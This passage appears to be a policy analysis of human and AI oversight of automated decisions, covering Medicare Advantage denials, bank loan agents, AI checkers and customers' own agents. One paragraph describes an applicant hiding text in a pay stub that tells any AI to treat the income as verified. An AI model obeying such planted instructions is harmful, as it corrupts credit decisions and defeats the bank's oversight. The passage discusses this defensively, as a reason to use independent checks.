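Appeals of Medicare Advantage denials provide evidence from real decisions. A health professional should already have reviewed any denial based on medical necessity, so a reversal often means that a second person disagreed with the first. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that the plans denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the plans at least partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

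The newest figures, from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), show that six large insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed. The 2025 reversal figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so it does not necessarily mean that reversals have become rarer.

Reversals are even more common for nursing facility admissions. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients or providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. naviHealth, the owner of nH Predict, handled half of the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. These figures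 don't show how much software contributed to the denials.

People choose which denials to appeal, so appeal results don't show that most denials are mistaken. People are more likely to appeal when the mistake is obvious or a doctor is willing to help. Some win only because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, so the first reviewer may have been right based on the original file. Other patients have a strong case but are too ill to appeal.

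Of every 1,000 denials in 2024, about 115 led to an appeal and 93 to a reversal. Nobody re-examined the other 885. Even if every reversal corrected a real mistake, the share of wrong denials could be from 9%, if those 885 were all correct, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

Only a random sample can narrow that range. HHS OIG randomly sampled 250 denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in a week of June 2019 and had experts review the case files. In its 2022 report, the agency estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80%, but it means that about one denial in eight was wrong despite the insurers' own reviews. The sample predates today's AI tools and the 2024 coverage rules, so CMS would learn a lot by repeating the study.

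### Ten thousand decisions a day

Suppose an AI agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 200 of them (2%) wrong. Each reviewer has six hours a day to read cases. The shares of errors caught in the table are assumptions, chosen so that slower review catches more. The last row also assumes that 140 of the 200 errors are among the 1,000 decisions with the highest risk scores.

| What people review | Minutes per decision | Share of the 200 errors caught | Errors left per day | Reviewers needed |
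|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 200 | 0 |
| Every decision, quickly | 1 | 30% | 140 | 28 |
| Every decision, with some care | 5 | 60% | 80 | 139 |
| Every decision, thoroughly | 15 | 90% | 20 | 417 |
| The 1,000 riskiest, thoroughly | 15 | 63% | 74 | 42 |

Thoroughly reviewing every decision would take 417 people, which would cancel most of the savings from using an agent. Thoroughly reviewing only the riskiest tenth would take 42 people and leave fewer errors than having 139 people spend five minutes on every decision. But if the risk score were no better than chance, the same 42 people would leave 182 errors.

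A reviewer who spends five minutes on each decision sees 72 a day. On average one or two are wrong, and on nearly a quarter of days none are. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 98% of the time, so a firm can't judge reviewers by their overall accuracy. In the mammogram and Pakistan experiments, by contrast, 30% to 50% of the altered advice was wrong. People tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare, so real reviewers might catch a smaller share of errors than the doctors did.

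Reviewers can also reverse correct decisions. If they reverse 1% of the 9,800 correct ones, they add 98 errors. Quick review would then leave 238 errors a day, compared with 200 without review. At a 2% error rate, review reduces total errors only if the share of errors that reviewers catch is more than 49 times the share of correct decisions they reverse.

### False assurance and misplaced blame

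Ben Green's 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, was the first full critique of human-review rules. Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people can't do the checking they require. He also argued that the policies do harm by reassuring officials who might otherwise have rejected a flawed system. When the system fails, the blame can fall on the employee who approved its output instead of the agency that bought it or the vendor that built it.

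The reviewer with 72 cases a day shows how this can happen. Her manager set the quota and someone else chose the software, but her name is on the decision. The alleged batch sign-offs at Cigna raise the same concern. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that software can affect a reviewer's attention and confidence even when she remains formally responsible.

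It is also hard to check afterward whether a reviewer thought independently. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), an analysis of the European Union's law, notes that it is unclear how to prove that an AI system did not influence a person's decision. A firm could get useful evidence by recording the reviewer's own answer before showing the machine's, as in the dermatology experiment. This takes time, so a firm might do it for only some cases.

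Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that people can oversee it, before they rely on human review. This seems right for banks and insurers too. But his critique is weaker against Medicare's rule on denials. A clinician who catches only a third of the wrong denials still spares those patients an appeal, and can't add wrongful denials if software has already approved the easy cases. The rule gives false assurance only if a plan or regulator treats the clinician's signature as proof that the denial was right.

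### Ways to make review work better

Defenders of human review reply that firms often design it badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for real oversight, including that reviewers should know they may override the system and should train on cases where it is known to be wrong. Overriding the system also should not hurt their careers when the firm measures them on speed. Effective challenge of a bank's models requires similar independence and standing.

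#### Warnings

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, the same proportion as in the Pakistan trial. One group saw the warning, which gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warning looks worthwhile, but it can fail if the other models make the same mistake.

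#### Second readers

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%, because both miss only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The gain is smaller if both read the same AI summary, as the two physicians in a Medicare appeal might. Some evidence supports letting one reviewer work without the machine's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI's two most likely answers improved when the AI was right but not when it was wrong. People who solved parts of the problem without seeing the AI's answers did not show this pattern.

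According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomized trial that year gave doctors an AI's opinion either before or after they formed their own. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

#### Seeded test errors

A firm could test its reviewers by planting known errors in the review queue and removing them before they take effect. Airport scanners sometimes test screeners this way, by showing them a fake image of a weapon. If the firm plants 40 errors in a day and reviewers catch 26, the catch rate is about 65%, give or take 15 percentage points. After 20 working days at that rate, the margin shrinks to about 3 points. The estimate holds only for errors like the planted ones, so the firm would need to base them on real mistakes and keep changing them. This method answers Green's demand for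 evidence most directly, because it measures a firm's own reviewers at their normal pace.

#### Workload caps

A cap gives reviewers time to read, but they may still defer to the machine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the percentage was above 25%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates worse. A cap is therefore likely to work best with warnings or seeded errors.

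#### Review aimed at risky cases

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a system for the federal food-benefit program in which software checks caseworkers' files before payment and flags specific problems, such as a data-entry error. A reviewer then confirms or dismisses each flag. The simulation assumes that each review takes five minutes and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they review. The 80% figure is optimistic compared with the dermatologists' results, but this task is easier because the software shows reviewers where to look. The Los Angeles experiment supports this use of AI, since the students gained most where they would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact.

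### The debate over accountability

In May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, questioned human in the loop as a way to control AI and suggested that keeping overall accountability is more important (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Neither institution is a US regulator, and the executives' remarks don't change any US rule that requires a clinician or a registered principal.

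Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*, notes that industry speakers at a Bloomberg event that fall still stressed keeping a human in the loop, and asks how long that will last.

Stressing accountability addresses part of Green's critique, because it puts responsibility on the executives who chose the system and set the workload. But it doesn't catch errors by itself, and a patient who goes without care gains little if an executive is held responsible a year later. It would help more if those executives also had to report how many of the machine's errors their reviewers catch. None of the US rules on denials, broker supervision or batch release expressly requires a firm to measure that.

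## An AI agent handling a loan application from start to finish

Federal credit law does not require a person to approve or refuse a consumer loan, so a bank can let an AI agent make the decision without human review. This avoids the problem of inattentive reviewers, but the bank still has legal duties at every step.

Suppose a woman applies in March 2027 for a $15,000 personal line of credit. The bank's AI agent collects her documents, gets her credit report, runs the bank's scoring model and decides to offer her $6,000. It sends her the offer in writing, and she accepts. In October it reviews her account and cuts the limit to $2,000. No employee looks at her file at any point.

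### The duties at each step

| Step | Main duty | Must a person act? | What the bank must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect documents | Regulation B's limits on what a lender may ask; identity checks under anti-money-laundering rules | No | Application and information used to evaluate it; identifying details until five years after the account closes |
| Query the credit bureau | A lawful purpose under the FCRA | No | The report, as information used in the evaluation |
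| Score | ECOA's ban on discrimination; SR 26-2 as guidance on the model | Not for each score, though the guidance calls for people to challenge the model | The inputs; documentation of the model is only guidance |
| Decide | ECOA; the OCC's underwriting standards | No, but Colorado may give her a human review afterward | The decision and the information behind it |
| Write the notice | Regulation B and FCRA section 615(a) | No | The notice and reasons, for 25 months |
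| Cut the credit line | The same notice duties, plus Colorado's law if it applies | No, with the same possible exception | The information used, the notice and the reasons, for 25 months |

An agent that chats with applicants while collecting their documents can break the law. For example, if an applicant mentions that she is getting married, the agent might ask whether she plans to have children, which Regulation B forbids.

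Her application gives the bank a lawful purpose for getting her credit report. She applied alone and relied only on her own income, so the bank would probably have no lawful purpose if the agent also pulled her husband's report. The bank can prevent this by having its connection to the credit bureau reject any request that does not match an open application.

The $6,000 offer is a counteroffer. If she accepts it, Regulation B does not require the bank to explain why it offered less than she asked for. If she doesn't, the bank must send her a refusal notice within 90 days of the offer. An agent could track that deadline, but sending the reasons with the offer is simpler and removes the need for a second notice.

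The October cut is a new adverse action, even though she has not applied for anything. The bank must notify her if the agent made the cut because she paid another lender late, but not if it did so because she missed payments on this account or stopped using it. The agent therefore has to record which fact triggered the cut.

If she already owes $3,500, the cut puts her over her new limit. Under Regulation Z, the main federal rule on credit disclosures, the bank must give her 45 days' notice before it charges a fee or a penalty rate for exceeding the new limit. If a second agent handles fees, it needs the date the first agent sent the notice.

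### Where a coverage agent would have to stop

The bank's agent granted $6,000 of the $15,000 on its own, but a Medicare Advantage plan's agent would have to hand the case to a clinician before approving only part of a nursing stay on grounds of medical necessity.

The difference is reasonable because a borrower who dislikes the offer can try another bank the same day, while a patient with a broken hip cannot switch health plans in time. Also, no professional has vouched for the borrower as the treating doctor has for the patient.

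These reasons are weaker for the October cut. The customer may have been counting on the credit to pay her rent, and she may learn about the cut only after it takes effect. The bank could delay each cut for a few days so the customer can object. But a customer in serious trouble could use those days to borrow the full $6,000, so the bank might reasonably skip the delay when it sees strong signs of fraud or default.

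### Whose authority the agent uses

The agent acts for the bank, and its offers can bind the bank even if no employee has read them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most states have adopted, allows software to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what it did. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) notes that this wording long predates AI agents.

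If the agent misplaces a digit and offers the woman $60,000 when she asked for $15,000, she has reason to suspect an error, and contract law usually lets a party cancel a contract over a mistake that the other side should have noticed. If the agent offers $12,000 when the bank's policy allowed only $8,000, she can't know the offer is a mistake, and the bank will probably have to honor it. The software that sends offers should therefore enforce the policy limit.

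### Checking steps, outcomes or instructions

Suppose the agent handles 600 applications a day and completes five steps for each, from collecting the documents to writing the notice. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 5% of applications (1 − 0.99⁵), or 29 a day, contain at least one error.

Having a person approve every step would require 3,000 checks a day, or 100 hours of work at two minutes each. Checking only the 600 outcomes, at five minutes each, would take 50 hours. It would also let the reviewer see the whole case, provided they look beyond the agent's summary.

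The bank could instead check the agent's standing instructions. Suppose they tell it to count only wages that arrive on a regular schedule. The agent would then understate the income of every nurse who picks up extra shifts. Someone reviewing one nurse's file might approve the result because the agent had correctly followed an instruction that sounds prudent. By reviewing the instruction itself, the bank could fix the problem for every applicant at once.

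A language model may not apply an instruction the same way every time, so reading the instructions is not enough. Before changing them, the bank could run the new version on 1,000 past applications and have a person review any whose outcome changed. The OCC's framework allows this. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may support its governance with approval authority at "meaningful lifecycle gates", such as before launch or after a major change.

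Human reviewers of a loan agent would sensibly make approving its instructions their first priority, followed by checking a random sample of outcomes against the original documents. Approving individual steps makes sense mainly where a mistake is hard to undo, such as when the agent is about to send money.

### Sub-agents and vendors

An agent may pass work to other agents. Suppose the bank's agent sends the woman's bank statements to a vendor's document-reading agent, which forwards the difficult pages to another company's model. That model misclassifies half of her salary as gifts, and the bank's agent scores her on the remaining income. A notice that cites "insufficient income" would name the right factor, but the income figure behind it would be wrong.

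The bank is responsible to the applicant for the whole chain of vendors and subcontractors. Under the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), from the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC, a bank should consider how much a vendor relies on subcontractors, and its contract can require the vendor to give notice before adding one. Advance notice works when hiring a subcontractor takes weeks, but an AI agent can start using a new service in the middle of a task.

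The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) describes a "growing disconnect" between the guidance's assumptions and the way banks now operate, though it supports the guidance's principles and opposes large-scale revisions for now. A bank can close part of the gap itself by setting its network to block any service it has not approved in advance.

The bank should also give each sub-agent less authority than the agent that called it. The document reader needs access to one customer's statements for a few minutes and doesn't need to query a credit bureau. If every handoff includes the application number, the task and the permission for it, the bank can later trace the mistaken salary to the model that misread it.

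Some people at the association's 2025 symposium on AI payments suggested that a bank should not be liable for an AI incident if it did not know that a vendor was using agents. That rule would reward banks for not asking vendors whether they use agents. Others pointed out that contracts can make vendors liable for risks they are poorly equipped to manage. A small vendor's promise to cover losses is worth little if one faulty update affects 50 banks.

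The vendor may also owe duties directly to the applicant. Regulation B defines a creditor as anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions, including by setting terms. A vendor that only reads documents probably doesn't meet that definition, but one whose agent decides who gets credit might. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a 2024 employment case, a federal judge let a discrimination claim proceed on the theory that a vendor whose software screened job applicants was acting as the employers' agent.

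### Whether one AI may oversee another

No federal consumer credit rule forbids a bank from using one AI to check another. A clinician, a registered principal or a drug maker's quality unit could also use an AI checker but could not give it final responsibility. The law does not require a human to review the loan agent's decisions, so an AI checker would add a safeguard beyond the legal minimum.

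The checker could also make human review practical. Suppose it catches 80% of the 29 faulty applications and wrongly flags 3% of the other 571. It would flag about 40 a day. At 15 minutes each, a person could review those thoroughly in 10 hours, compared with 150 hours for all 600. About six faulty applications would still get through, so someone should also read a sample of the ones the checker passed.

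These figures depend on the checker making different mistakes from the agent. If an applicant hides text in a pay stub that instructs any AI to treat the income as verified, a checker that reads the same pay stub may follow that instruction too. A better checker would compare the income the agent entered with deposit records from a separate source. The agent also should not be able to change the checker's settings.

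A bank might let the checker put a case on hold but not release one, since a wrongful hold usually causes only a delay. But Regulation B's 30-day deadline still applies to applications on hold, so a person has to resolve them. That person also needs the authority to turn off the checker if it starts holding every application.

### Three positions on control

The widest disagreement is over how much an agent should do before a person gets involved. One position is that a person should approve every consequential act. Medicare applies this position to coverage denials in its clinician rule, and the FDA applies it to manufacturing documents in its letter to Purolea. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) suggests a limited version, in which agents that make payments pause for confirmation when a merchant or an amount is unusual.

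Besides the limits on reviewers' attention, another problem with this position is that a consequential act is hard to define. Misreading a bank statement, a seemingly trivial step, can settle the outcome before anyone reaches the step called "decision". If the bank counts every such step as consequential, its reviewers again face 3,000 approvals a day.

Another position is that people should monitor an agent and be able to stop it. FINRA's suggestions to brokerage firms on activity logs and shutdown authority reflect this view, and the Market Access Rule adds automatic limits. Monitoring and limits such as a cap on daily refusals do little for one applicant whose salary the agent misread, and she has probably received her refusal notice before anyone looks.

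The federal bank agencies mostly favor a third position, which holds the firm responsible for results and lets it choose its controls. SR 26-2 leaves the controls on agents to each bank's risk management, and the OCC's framework says only that higher-consequence uses "may warrant" more direct human oversight. The Consumer Bankers Association takes a similar view of payments, saying that statutes and regulations may not need immediate changes and that the industry should consider private rules like those of the card networks.

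Accountability works only if someone finds the fault and can act on it. Refused applicants rarely know enough to complain about a misread document, and examiners must now meet a stricter standard to criticize a bank before it suffers a loss. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to drop the policies that tightened this standard, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

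### Agents that customers bring to their bank

Customers have begun to use their own AI agents, which the bank has neither chosen nor tested. An agent might pay bills, move savings to the account with the best rate or apply for a loan. Tom's Hardware reported in *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* that banks had detected agents entering customers' accounts and attempting transactions, in breach of the banks' policies.

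Several large banks changed their terms in the fall of 2026. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that JPMorgan Chase's terms of October 27 bar third parties from logging in with a customer's credentials. A customer who gives an outside AI access despite this accepts all the losses, even from unintended actions. The same day, Bank of America warned its customers against giving their login details to agents.

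Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on November 24. The bank may treat requests from an AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, and may block some tools, according to its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). Colliander adds that the customer must withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof of the withdrawal and show it to the bank on request. The bank explains that it can't always see customers give or withdraw permission, because they can do so outside its systems.

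The bank already had a similar rule for people. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force from May, made a customer responsible for all actions by someone she had authorized, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law provided otherwise. She remained responsible until she told the bank to stop and it had a reasonable chance to act. The rule suits a relative she has known for years better than software that can misread a web page and make 30 payments in a minute.

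Banks have a legitimate security reason to block software that logs in with a customer's password, because they cannot easily tell the software from a thief. They also have a commercial reason, since an agent that keeps moving savings to the highest rate would make their low-interest deposits more expensive.

#### Who bears the loss

Suppose a customer gives an AI agent her bank login to pay her bills, and it sends $900 to the wrong company. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, generally limits her loss from an unauthorized transfer to $50 if she reports it within two business days of discovering the problem. The limit rises to $500 if she reports it later but within 60 days of her statement. The bank has the burden of proving that she authorized the transfer.

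However, Regulation E does not count a transfer as unauthorized if the customer gave her login to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Goodwin considers it largely settled that a customer who gives her login to an AI bears the loss even if the AI exceeds her instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association, whose members would benefit from that reading, treats the question as open. Colliander notes that neither regulators nor courts have tested that reading. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns banks that they could face dramatically more liability because of AI agents.

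The definition of an unauthorized transfer favors the banks when an agent makes an honest mistake. If the company that runs the agent counts as the "person" who made the transfer, the bank can point out that the customer gave that company her login. If the agent runs on her own computer and no other person is involved, the transfer may not qualify as unauthorized, because the definition requires that someone other than the customer initiated it.

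She has a better argument if a criminal hijacks the agent, because the exception for shared logins does not apply when someone obtains the login through fraud or robbery. The bank could reply that the criminal never had her password and only manipulated software that had it, and a court would have to decide whether that difference matters.

Wells Fargo also demands proof, while Regulation E requires the customer only to notify the bank. If a customer told the bank on Monday that the agent no longer had permission and the agent paid someone on Wednesday, she should not lose her protection because she failed to save a screenshot. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, does not let a contract waive the rights the Act gives consumers, and both Wells Fargo's and JPMorgan's terms apply only as far as the law allows.

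Other kinds of payment follow different rules:

- **Credit cards.** Regulation Z caps the customer's loss at $50 unless the user had actual, implied or apparent authority, a test that could cover an agent that went too far. The customer may also dispute a purchase that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, in which case the merchant usually bears the loss.
- **Business payments and wire transfers.** State law generally binds the customer to a payment, even an unauthorized one, if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.
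- **Stablecoins and other new systems.** The Consumer Bankers Association warns that these may offer less protection than cards, and that an agent looking for a lower price may choose them anyway.

The company that runs the agent can best prevent its mistakes but is perhaps the least likely to pay for them. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as instructed but leaves the passenger only an hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. Whether she authorized that ticket depends on common law and on what she told the agent. People at the association's symposium doubted that many customers would sue over small losses, because legal fees are high and most terms of service require arbitration.

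Visa has put some of this responsibility on the companies behind the agents. According to Goodwin, these companies must register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. A federal rule could extend similar duties to bank transfers. For now, the pressure on banks comes from California. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on December 8 that the state is examining whether major banks unfairly shift these losses to customers.

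#### Identity and permission

Part of this dispute arises because an agent with a customer's password looks to the bank like the customer. The customer could instead have the bank issue the agent its own digital key. The key might let the agent view her balance and pay three named companies up to $200 each until June 30. If she canceled the key at the bank, it would stop working at once, and nobody would need a screenshot to prove she had canceled it. OAuth, a widely used technical standard, already lets people give apps this kind of limited permission.

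In February 2026, the cybersecurity center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical standards, released a concept paper on how existing identity standards could apply to AI agents. The paper covers how to identify an agent, limit what it may do and link its actions to the person who authorized them. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies, including banks.

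The same approach would help with the bank's own loan agent, whose sub-agents could each carry a key for one loan application. A key shows which agent acted and what it had permission to do, but not whether it understood its instructions. It would therefore settle the dispute over the canceled permission but not the one over the missed flight.

### Agents that trade for customers

Some brokerage firms have welcomed customers' agents. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026) reports that Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents to their accounts in May, and that these agents can trade stocks and make credit card purchases.

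On June 23, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee published a letter to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins about such services. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, accept that AI agents may help investors make faster and better-informed decisions, but write that agentic trading raises serious questions about investor protection and market integrity. The lawmakers asked whether existing securities law is sufficient or Congress needs to act (Orrick, *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities*, 2026). They also want the SEC to clarify the legal responsibilities of brokers, AI developers and "AI agents themselves" (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026).

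Existing rules cover part of this. The SEC would have to hold the people and companies behind the agent responsible, and the broker is already subject to the Market Access Rule and Rule 3110. But Regulation Best Interest covers only recommendations by the broker or its staff. If a retiree's own agent puts all her savings into one volatile stock, the broker has generally made no recommendation, and a market-access limit will not stop an order she can afford.

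The agent's developer might count as an investment adviser if it charges for advice tailored to a customer, and would then owe her a fiduciary duty. A company that sells a general-purpose model could reply that it offers software and that the customer chose how to use it. The most important gap for the SEC to close is that a customer could get personal investment advice from an agent without any firm having a duty to make sure the advice suits her.
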